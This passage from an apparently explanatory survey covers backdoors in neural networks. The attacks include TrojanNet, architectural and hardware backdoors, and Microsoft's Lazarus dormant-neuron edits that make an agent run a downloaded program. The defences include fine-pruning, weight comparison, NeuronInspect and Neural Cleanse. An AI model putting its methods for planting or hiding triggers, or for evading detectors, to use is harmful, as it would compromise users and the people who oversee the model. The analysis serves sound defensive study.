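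The perfect success rate is not very surprising, because the module receives only the sixteen pixels in its patch. A digitally added trigger gives it exactly the same input whatever the rest of the picture shows, so the module will respond to it the same way every time. A code printed on a real road sign would be a harder test, because it would have to fall on the right patch of the camera's picture, and blur or shadow would change the pixel values. Training on noise might also make the module classify a smudged trigger as noise.

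The small losses of accuracy probably come from clean pictures on which the module reacted, since it can't change any label when it outputs exact zeros. PubFig and ImageNet both lost 0.1 points, and their patches also failed the noise test most often, at 0.12% and 0.15%. Tang and colleagues write that the loss was zero on all four tasks, but their results list 0.1 for these two. The comparison on PubFig may not be quite fair, since the settings for BadNets list 65 labels and the TrojanNet results list 83.

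### The extra branch gives TrojanNet away

TrojanNet adds a second path to a standard image classifier's known sequence of layers, running from sixteen pixels directly to the output. Anyone who compares the infected model's structure with the declared design will see the extra path. The hired trainer that Gu and colleagues describe couldn't use this attack, because the customer specified the design.

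A buyer could remove the backdoor without finding it. TrojanNet leaves the original weights unchanged, so the buyer could copy them into a trusted version of the declared architecture, which wouldn't contain the added module. The attack therefore depends on people running a downloaded model as they received it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process pictures and text together. Training one is so expensive that developers usually download a finished package, which contains the weights and the code that defines the model's structure. They test the model's performance but tend to trust the code.

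An architectural backdoor is a backdoor in that code. Briglia and colleagues built one that checks the input for a particular piece of text. If the text is present, the code adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations in one of the middle layers, which shifts the model towards the attacker's goal. Otherwise it adds zero, which leaves the activations unchanged. The backdoor is a small addition to an existing step, whereas TrojanNet uses a separate network.

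The backdoor can also do more than change a label. Briglia and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks such as answering questions about pictures, generating images and ranking search results. They could make an image generator add harmful content to a scene while keeping the rest, or make a classifier favour a certain brand. Developers often reuse components such as the part that processes text, so one infected component could end up in several products.

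Comparing structures would in principle reveal this backdoor too, but a reviewer has to find a few lines that resemble ordinary model code inside a large package. Briglia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which architectural backdoors were hard to detect even in simpler networks. They propose an audit that examines the code a model runs as well as its weights, and follows the activations from layer to layer to find where a trigger changes them.

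### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

The attack in *HAMLOCK* splits the backdoor between the model's weights and the chip that runs the model, without adding a branch to the model. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attacker alters at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. A small circuit on the chip detects those values, and a second circuit then adds a large amount to the target label's score.

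The attack needs both halves to work well. On the altered chip, the simplest version succeeded on every triggered picture, for all four datasets and every model the researchers tried. A version that used several neurons succeeded roughly 95% of the time. On an ordinary chip, the same model gave the wrong label to fewer than 1% of triggered pictures. Clean accuracy fell by a few per cent at most, a larger loss than TrojanNet's.

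This defeats detectors that search for a pattern that changes the label, because no such pattern exists in the model alone. Help Net Security reports that neither Neural Cleanse nor MNTD, another system for spotting tampered models, found anything. Methods that check individual inputs did about as well as chance, although they caught an ordinary backdoor with the same square trigger almost every time. Retraining the model on clean data or removing some of its neurons did not weaken the attack either.

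The chip is no easier to check, because the extra circuits took up at most about 0.1 per cent of its area and normal variation between chips mostly hid their power use. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that a defence would have to verify the manufactured chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

The attack requires an unusual amount of access, because the attacker has to control the chip's design or manufacture and also know the model's weights. The researchers consider two scenarios, in which a customer gives an untrusted manufacturer a model that the customer either downloaded or trained. In both, the customer had the original weights and could find the altered neurons if the finished device allowed its weights to be read.

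### Reprogramming dormant neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a special chip by editing a few neurons. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents Lazarus, an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for instance to run commands on a computer. The attack uses dormant neurons, which rarely activate in normal use, so changing one has little effect on ordinary answers. The attacker edits a few of them so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to write a command, which the agent then runs with whatever permissions it has.

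A backdoor in a language model can involve only a few neurons. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) gives the number as fewer than ten. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test that used ten neurons in an agent model with eight billion parameters. The researchers asked the agent to repair a faulty server. It worked normally for three turns, until the server returned a particular error message. The agent then issued a command to download and run an external program.

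Other triggers can be just as ordinary. In an example from Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a change of date activates the backdoor during a routine task. A safety test run before that date would not detect the backdoor, however many questions it contained.

The attack takes fewer resources than data poisoning. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the attacker needs only enough computing power to run the model and permission to change the file that holds its weights. An attacker could get that permission through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones. The attack may also require little expertise. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as reporting that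 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked out most of the attack autonomously. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

This attack changes only the values of the weights. The model keeps the same layers and number of neurons, so the comparison that exposes TrojanNet would not detect the backdoor.

### Comparing the weights with the original

The strongest check against edits like these is to compare the model with a copy that nobody has tampered with. If nobody was supposed to change the model after its release, the buyer only needs to compare the file's checksum with the one the developer published, which will reveal a change to even a single weight.

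The comparison doesn't require triggered inputs and, unlike most other detection methods, doesn't require guessing what the trigger looks like or which label it targets. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

Many models have been changed for legitimate reasons. A company may download a language model and fine-tune it on its own documents, which changes most of the weights. The defender then has to decide which changes are suspicious. Microsoft advises comparing every version with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. Fine-tuning tends to change weights a little throughout the model, while planted neurons involve large changes in a few places. If the weights of most neurons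 differ from the base model by about 2% of their size, and those of eight neurons differ by 200%, the defender would have reason to inspect those eight.

An attacker who expects this check might hide the edit among broader changes. Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to examine the weights, and its researchers found that such agents can identify abnormal edits. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show the method would work against an attacker who designs around it. Without those rates, it is hard to judge how reliable an agent's approval of a model is.

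A comparison also shows only what has changed since the original. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the original already contains the backdoor, so a perfect match doesn't show that the model is clean. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, the weights change throughout the model, much as they would after clean fine-tuning. Comparing only the weights can also miss a backdoor in the model's code or in the chip.

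For these reasons, a model's history matters as well as its contents. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, the protections Microsoft is developing for Foundry, its platform for AI models, include checks on where a model came from, a restriction to trusted publishers, and cryptographic signatures. A signature lets a buyer verify who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the publisher's own data or staff were trustworthy.

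Sometimes there is no original to compare with. A customer who pays an outside firm to train a network receives only one version, and if the firm is dishonest, that version is infected. If an intruder entered a developer's systems before the first release, the developer may have no earlier copy to trust. Some companies sell a fine-tuned model without saying which model they started from, and others let customers send inputs to a model but never release its weights. Even public models may lack a reference, as the Caffe Model Zoo entries without a checksum did.

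Users in this position can still limit the damage. Help Net Security lists Microsoft's recommendations for agents, which include granting only the permissions a task requires, running the agent's code in an isolated environment, and asking a person to approve important actions. These measures help whether or not the model is infected. To find out whether it is, users have to look for signs of a backdoor in the model.

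## Why the backdoor stays silent on clean inputs

An infected network has to classify ordinary pictures correctly and still give the attacker's answer when it receives the trigger. Tang and colleagues describe this with a simplified equation,

$$y = g(x)\,h(x) + f(x)\,(1-h(x)), \qquad 0 \le h(x) \le 1,$$

where $f$ is the normal model, $g$ is the malicious answer and $h$ recognises the trigger. The value of $h$ works as a switch between the other two. It should be close to 1 when the trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise.

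### What a leaking switch does

Suppose the normal model sees a clean photograph of a stop sign and assigns a probability of 0.95 to "stop" and 0.01 to "speed limit". The malicious answer is "speed limit" with a probability of 1.

| Value of $h$ | "stop" | "speed limit" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | stop |
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.109 | stop |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | speed limit |

When $h$ is 0, the infected network gives exactly the same output as the normal model. When $h$ is 1, it gives only the malicious answer. When $h$ is 0.1, part of the malicious answer leaks into the output, and the score for "speed limit" rises from 0.01 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The label is still "stop", so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the leak on this picture.

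The same leak would change the label on a harder picture. If the sign is dirty and the normal model gives "stop" 0.50 and "speed limit" 0.45, the leak changes these to 0.45 and 0.505, which makes the label wrong. In general, if the correct label leads the target label by $d$, the label changes once $h$ exceeds $d/(1+d)$, which is about 0.48 for the clear sign and 0.05 for the dirty one. An attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy therefore needs $h$ to be very close to 0 on nearly every clean picture.

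### Two ways to keep the switch off

Tang and colleagues write that a poisoned network learns $g$ and $h$ implicitly from the poisoned data, so nobody has to build the switch. The clean training pictures keep $h$ low because any leak increases their loss. For the clear stop sign, a leak of 0.1 raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.051 to 0.157. The increase is $-\ln(1-h)$, and every clean picture whose label isn't the target adds a similar penalty. The loss on poisoned pictures falls as $h$ rises, so the overall loss is lowest when $h$ follows the trigger closely.

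The equation is only an approximation for these networks, because poisoning can also change $f$. When Gu and colleagues used the bomb trigger, accuracy fell by 12 points on clean speed-limit signs and rose from 91.0% to 91.4% on warning signs. A switch leaking towards "speed limit" can't explain this pattern, because the leak should, if anything, help the network recognise real speed-limit signs. The poisoned data therefore probably altered the normal classification as well.

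In TrojanNet, $f$ is the original model itself, and the small added module computes $g$ and $h$ together. Training the module on noise keeps $h$ near 0. Between 99.85% and 99.98% of random patches left every output of the module below 0.0001. With Tang and colleagues' merging weight of 0.7, an output that small can change the predicted label only if the original model's scores for its top two labels are within about 0.0002 of each other.

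The remaining 0.02% to 0.15% of patches are not all false alarms, because the module's output has to exceed about 0.43 to override a fully confident classifier, or 0.02 if the correct label leads by only 0.05. Some of the failures would also disappear in a sign classifier, which keeps only 43 of the 4,368 outputs the module apparently had during the test. However, random patches of photographs rarely look like a trigger, and the test gives no separate rate for codes that differ from a trigger by a pixel or two, which are the most likely to make the module react.

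### Finding the neurons that respond to the trigger

If a poisoned network learns a switch, some of its neurons should respond to the trigger and to little else. Gu and colleagues looked for such neurons in their BadNets. In the digit networks, some of the first layer's filters (small sets of weights) seemed only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles and the network had to build its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not change the average activity of the other neurons in that layer.

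Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons before adapting the network to Swedish signs. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs, which is stronger evidence than a picture of activations because it shows that the neurons influence the output. Accuracy on clean signs also fell. Amplifying the neurons should have made no difference on clean signs if they had been completely silent, so they probably responded weakly to some of them.

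Gu and colleagues could find these neurons because they had the trigger and could compare activations with and without it, which a buyer can't do. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a method that needs only clean inputs. (This is a different Liu from the first author of *Trojaning Attack*.) The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points.

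"Fine-Pruning" describes a defense that removes neurons in order of their average activation on clean inputs, lowest first, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by four percentage points. It was tested on the last convolutional layer of three infected networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Removing the first neurons changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. The next neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowered the attack's success rate while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Further pruning removed neurons that the normal task needed. By the four-point limit, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

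The backdoor depended on neurons that are idle on clean data, but its success rate dropped sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Most of the idle neurons had nothing to do with the trigger. Clean networks also have many idle neurons, so a defender can't tell from idleness alone whether a network is infected.

Idle neurons also explain why retraining on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on at least one training input. The neurons behind the backdoor are inactive on clean inputs, so retraining leaves them unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore removed idle neurons before retraining the network, a method they call fine-pruning. The table gives the attack's success rate after each treatment. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success.

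| Network | Attack | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and sometimes raised it.

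### Trigger neurons and normal neurons can overlap

The pruning-aware attack in the table is Liu and colleagues' own attempt to defeat pruning. The attacker removes the idle neurons from a clean network, trains the smaller network on poisoned data, and then puts the removed neurons back with lower biases so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes will remove these idle neurons first, while the backdoor shares its neurons with the normal task. In face recognition, pruning didn't weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In speech recognition, cutting the attack's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points for the ordinary attack.

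A neuron can serve both the clean task and the backdoor because its activation varies in strength. It may respond moderately to a red edge and very strongly to the trigger sticker, and later layers can treat the two levels differently. Retraining still helps here because the shared neurons are active on clean inputs, so their weights can change.

The backdoor and the normal task can share neurons even when the attacker doesn't plan it. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from *Trojaning Attack* that silencing the trojan neurons can badly damage normal performance, which was one reason they built a separate module. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by pulses, after a clean-label attack. Removing idle neurons up to a four-point loss of accuracy didn't reliably weaken the backdoor. The paper argues that because the attacker poisons the data and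 doesn't edit the weights directly, the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses. That can't be the whole reason, because BadNets also relies on poisoned data alone and did produce neurons dedicated to the trigger.

In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the attacker instead builds the backdoor into the weights of a vision transformer, an image model that divides a picture into patches. The neurons that act as the backdoor's switch are active on clean pictures. Fine-pruning removed 644 neurons and lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 74.4%, but left the switch in place.

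Results for language models are mixed. In pruning tests reported in *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing requests was concentrated enough for pruning to damage it before the model's general ability. Pruning individual weights throughout the model cut the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but the model's MMLU score fell to about 0.30, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as spread out as the model's general ability, and it sometimes got stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated.

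Later researchers have defined backdoor neurons by how much the trigger changes their activation. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), methods limited to clean data still identify few of the neurons with large changes. In a comparison in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), fine-pruning preserved accuracy but left an attack success rate of about 32%. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan completely without harming normal performance.

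### Why testing misses the backdoor

Testing on clean pictures measures only how the network behaves when $h$ is close to 0. Adding more clean pictures makes that measurement more precise but does not test how the network behaves when $h = 1$.

A tester could try to find the trigger by adding random patterns to clean photographs. Suppose the tester knows that the trigger is a four-by-four pattern of black and white pixels and knows its exact position. Each random pattern then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the trigger. Testing 10,000 photographs with one random pattern each would give about a 14% chance of at least one match.

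If the tester doesn't know the position, a 32-by-32-pixel picture has 841 places for the patch, which gives about 55 million combinations of pattern and position. A 299-by-299-pixel picture gives about 5.7 billion. The larger difficulty is that the tester has no reason to expect a black-and-white code, since the trigger might be a yellow square or a pair of sunglasses.

The more triggers an attacker plants, the more likely a tester is to hit one by chance. A TrojanNet with a trigger for each of 43 labels responds to one code in about 1,500, and one with 1,000 triggers responds to one in 66. A tester who hit a trigger would still have to work out that the changed label was more than an ordinary error, for example by adding the same code to several other pictures.

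### Backdoors that wait for a second condition

Even a tester who has the trigger can miss a backdoor that also needs a second condition. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one that activates only after the user adapts the model to a new task through visual prompt learning. In this method, the user leaves the downloaded model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to add around every picture. A fixed list then translates the model's old labels into labels for the new task. In the switch equation, $h$ is close to 1 only when a picture has both the border and the trigger.

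The attacker doesn't know which border the user will train, so they first train one on similar pictures. They then hold this border fixed and retrain the model on a mixture of triggered pictures with the target label, clean pictures from the new task, and pictures from the model's original training data. The attacker repeats both steps once. The original pictures preserve the model's accuracy on its original task, which fell from about 70% to 6% when Yang and colleagues left them out.

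The attack was tested on models trained on ImageNet, with a white square as the trigger. Before adaptation, the infected models gave the target label to 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures, the same rate as a clean model. After adaptation, the attack on one of them, ResNet50, succeeded on 98.7% of triggered pictures of animals and vehicles, 99.2% of house numbers and 96.9% of satellite images.

The before and after figures come from different tasks. ImageNet's test set has 1,000 equally common labels, so 0.10% is the share of pictures that belong to the target label anyway. The infected ResNet50 mislabelled 24.16% of the triggered ImageNet pictures, the same share as the clean one. But its accuracy on ImageNet pictures without the trigger was 72.03%, an error of about 28%. If both figures are right, the trigger made the infected model more accurate, which is hard to explain. This may be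 a reporting error, but it is a reason to test independently how silent the backdoor is.

The infected model also differs from a clean one in ordinary use. Its ImageNet accuracy was four percentage points below the clean model's 76.15%, and a user who knew the published figure might ask why. Few users would complain about its accuracy on the animal and vehicle task, which was 91%, against 52% for a clean model with a border. It did better there because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

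Six existing defences did poorly against the attack. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (June 2026), Neural Cleanse and a second scanner called ABS judged all six infected models clean, while MNTD caught the largest ones and missed most of the others. The attacker needs a reasonable guess about the user's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with face photographs and then adapted it to animals and vehicles, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten labels. The attack also depends on the user choosing prompt learning and following the recommended list of labels. Help Net Security reports no known case outside the laboratory.

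Other backdoors stay inactive until fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor in an image model and suppresses it before publishing the model. The user's fine-tuning then reactivates it. So even if a scan of the downloaded model finds no backdoor, the user would have to scan again after fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

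All of these backdoors are hard to find in practice, but somebody may invent a better detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in two settings an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector would find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A detector is "efficient" if its running time remains practical as the problem gets larger.

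In the first setting, the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The infected model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It contains the checking procedure, which plays the role of $h$, and changes its output only when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the infected and original models differ. The construction works for any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

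The result still holds in part if the defender has the weights, because no efficient method can reconstruct a working trigger from them. But Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to disguise the checking procedure, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it and reject the model without seeing the backdoor work.

The second setting is harder for the attacker, because the defender has the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers only special networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the designer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights, which gives

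$$\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The model chooses between two labels by the sign of a sum of terms $w_i \cos(2\pi t_i)$, where the $w_i$ are trained weights and each $t_i$ is computed from the input using random weights $g_i$. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each $t_i$ by about a whole number plus one half. The whole number doesn't affect the cosine, but the half reverses its sign, since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$. Every term therefore changes sign, and so does the label.

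Without the key, telling these weights from the random weights of a clean network is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), the same kind of problem that modern encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one-layer ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, under a different assumption. In the cosine network, the whole hidden layer takes part in the backdoor, so there is no separate group of trigger neurons to find. However, anyone who obtains a clean input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

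These proofs rule out a detector that works on every backdoor, but they don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. They compare the infected network with one whose random weights come from a known distribution, whereas most networks in use have many layers, and training has changed all of their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) names both limits and tries to extend the approach to ordinary image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of networks by scrambling them with a cryptographic technique, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as far from practical.

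The proofs also don't cover backdoors planted through poisoned data, which Goldwasser and colleagues suspect are detectable. Kaneko (2026) proved a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks that plant the trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule differs from detecting that a model is infected. Reconstruction also requires triggered examples, which someone checking a model before use doesn't have.

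## Finding the target label from explanation heatmaps

NeuronInspect, a detector by Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, computes heatmaps for every label from a few clean pictures and checks whether one label's heatmaps differ sharply from the rest. If so, the model is probably infected and that label is probably the target. The defender doesn't learn what the trigger looks like. Huang and colleagues describe NeuronInspect as the first effective detector that works without triggered pictures or a reconstruction of the trigger.

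### From a clean picture to a heatmap

A heatmap usually explains the label a network has chosen. For NeuronInspect, the defender computes one for every label, including plainly wrong ones. If the network has 43 labels, a photograph of a stop sign gives 43 heatmaps. One shows which pixels raise the "stop" logit, another which pixels raise the "speed limit" logit, and so on.

Each heatmap starts from the gradient. Close to a particular picture $X$, the logit for label $y$ is roughly a linear function of the pixels,

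$$f_y(X) \approx \omega_y \cdot X + b_y, \qquad \omega_y = \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial X},$$

so the gradient $\omega_y$ gives the weight of each pixel in that function. Huang and colleagues change the standard method by discarding negative values during the backward pass. The pass starts at the logit and moves back through the layers, multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding up the paths that lead to the same pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the "speed limit" logit at a rate of 3 through one neuron and lowers it at a rate of 5 through another. The true gradient is −2. Dropping the negative path gives the pixel a value of 3 instead.

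Huang and colleagues call the result "rectified saliency". It shows where some part of the network could raise the label's score, rather than the net effect of changing a pixel. This makes sense when searching for a trigger, because other paths might otherwise cancel the trigger's influence on a clean picture.

It isn't obvious that a heatmap of a clean picture would show any trace of the trigger. The switch equation, $y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1-h(x))$, suggests why it might. For the target label, the malicious answer $g$ is 1, and the gradient is

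$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = (1-f)\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} + (1-h)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

On a clean picture of some other sign, both $f$ and $h$ are close to 0, which leaves roughly $\partial h/\partial x + \partial f/\partial x$. The target label's heatmap is therefore an ordinary heatmap plus a map of the pixels that affect the switch $h$, which should be the pixels the sticker would cover. For every other label $g$ is 0, so the switch can only lower the score, and discarding negative values should remove most of its effect on the heatmap. The equation is only a rough guide because it describes probabilities, while NeuronInspect uses logits.

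The heatmap also can't show any trace of the trigger unless some trigger neurons respond slightly to small changes in a clean picture, because inactive neurons pass back no gradient. Gu and colleagues' experiment with amplified neurons suggests that some trigger neurons are slightly active on clean pictures, which would be enough. But an attacker can train the trigger neurons to stay inactive on clean pictures, and Tang and colleagues report that NeuronInspect gave TrojanNet about the same score as a clean model.

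### Three scores for each label

A sticker is small, forms a single patch and works on any picture. Huang and colleagues therefore expect the target label's heatmaps to highlight a small, connected area that stays the same across pictures. They score each property, and a low score is suspicious for all three.

The first score is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of all the pixels in the heatmap $M$:

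$$f_{\text{sparse}}(M) = \sum_{i,j} |M_{i,j}|.$$

A 32-by-32 heatmap with a value of 0.9 at 36 pixels and 0 elsewhere has an L1 norm of 32.4, while one with a value of 0.1 at every pixel has an L1 norm of 102.4. *NeuronInspect* confusingly describes the target's heatmap as "least sparse", which normally means the opposite of what the paper intends. The formula and the rest of the text make clear that the target should have the smallest L1 norm. Huang and colleagues describe the target's heatmaps as "sparse, centralized and unique" on their poster about the method.

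The total depends on brightness as well as area. If the 36 pixels each had a value of 5, they would add up to 180, more than the heatmap with 0.1 everywhere. The switch equation adds something to the target's heatmap, which should make its total larger. Tang and colleagues also suggest that the gradient is much larger in the trigger area than elsewhere. The target could still have the smallest total if training on poisoned pictures had made the network rely less on that label's normal features, or if the defender first scaled all heatmaps to the same maximum, which Huang and colleagues don't mention doing.

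The second score measures roughness. A Laplacian filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, which gives zero wherever the brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. The score is the sum of the absolute results:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(M) = \|\nabla^2 M\|_1.$$

A heatmap that is dark except for four scattered pixels of value 1 has a roughness of 32, because each pixel contributes 4 at its own position and 1 at each of its four neighbours. If the four pixels form a two-by-two block, the roughness is 16, because each contributes only 2 at its own position and the eight pixels along the block's sides contribute 1 each. The L1 norm is 4 in both cases. But an entirely dark heatmap has a roughness of 0, so a low value doesn't have to come from a compact patch.

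For the third score, the defender turns each heatmap into a map of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the value exceeds a threshold. XOR then compares the maps $T(M_1), \dots, T(M_k)$ from $k$ clean pictures:

$$f_{\text{persistent}} = \|T(M_1) \oplus T(M_2) \oplus \cdots \oplus T(M_k)\|_1.$$

For two maps, XOR gives 1 where exactly one of them has a 1, so the score counts the pixels that changed. With more maps, a chain of XORs gives 1 wherever an odd number of maps have a 1, which is slightly different from counting changed pixels. If the target's heatmap highlights the same 36 pixels in ten pictures, the score is 0. With an eleventh identical heatmap, the score is 36, although the highlighted pixels are still the same in every picture.

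This flaw may matter little in practice. Suppose an ordinary label highlights a different random tenth of the pixels in each picture. The chance that an odd number of $k$ maps highlight a given pixel is $(1 - 0.8^k)/2$, or about 0.45 for ten maps. With 1,024 pixels, the score would be around 457, far above both 0 and 36. The gap would be smaller for real heatmaps, which probably overlap because the signs tend to be in the middle of the picture. Counting the pixels highlighted in some pictures but not in others would measure persistence regardless of whether the number of pictures is odd or even.

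The last step is a weighted sum,

$$f_{\text{combine}} = \lambda_{sp} f_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{sm} f_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_{pe} f_{\text{persistent}},$$

which gives each label a single number. Huang and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 1 and 1 for MNIST, and 1, 1 and 10 for GTSRB.

### Picking out the unusual label

The defender now has one combined score per label and must decide whether the lowest is low enough to be suspicious. Suppose a ten-label classifier produces the scores 52, 49, 55, 50, 47, 18, 53, 51, 48 and 54. The sixth label's score looks unusually low, and the anomaly index measures how unusual it is.

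In order, the two middle scores are 50 and 51, so the median is 50.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 32.5, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2.5. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median divided by the MAD:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{\text{MAD}} = \frac{32.5}{2.5} = 13.$$

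The result is often also divided by 1.4826. For normally distributed scores, 1.4826 times the MAD is about one standard deviation, so the scaled index can be read as a number of standard deviations. Here the lowest score has a scaled index of 8.8, and the next-lowest, 47, has one of only 0.9. Huang and colleagues expect the target to have a low score, so they ignore labels above the median and flag any remaining label whose index is greater than 2.

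They take this method from *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and colleagues, 2013), which criticises the common practice of looking for values more than three standard deviations from the mean. An outlier shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation, which makes the outlier look less extreme. In the example, the mean is 47.7 and the standard deviation is 10.7, so the score of 18 is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and the rule would not flag it. With ten scores, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

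The median and MAD tolerate several outliers. If four of the ten labels had a score of 18 and the other six had scores from 50 to 55, each of the four would still have a scaled index of 5.5. If a fifth label dropped to 18, the index would fall to 0.7 and the defender would find nothing. The method therefore assumes that most labels are uninfected, which isn't true of Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack.

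### Trigger reconstruction in Neural Cleanse

Huang and colleagues compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, which uses the same kind of outlier test on a different measurement. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Changing any picture so that a clean network calls it "speed limit" should take a fairly large alteration. In an infected network, a sticker is enough. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest alteration that makes the network give label $i$ to every picture. For a target label $t$ with a trigger of size $|T_t|$, they expect

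$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The first part follows from the definition, since the trigger is an alteration that works. The second part assumes that attackers keep the trigger small to avoid notice.

To estimate these sizes, the defender treats each label in turn as a possible target and searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x(1-m) + p\,m),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

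over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the stamped pictures receive the label $y_t$. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The values in the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, which lets the defender adjust them gradually by following gradients. During the search, Wang and colleagues change $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. Afterwards they compare the L1 norms of the masks and flag any label that is unusually small, with a scaled anomaly index above 2.

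The six infected networks tested, four made with BadNets and two with Trojaning Attack, all had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. For the infected traffic-sign network, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a mask in the same place whose values totaled 14.71. The search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the trigger the attacker planted. The match was much looser for the two face networks that Liu, Ma and colleagues had infected with Trojaning Attack. In one, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the reconstructed mask totaled only 311 and was in a different part of the picture.

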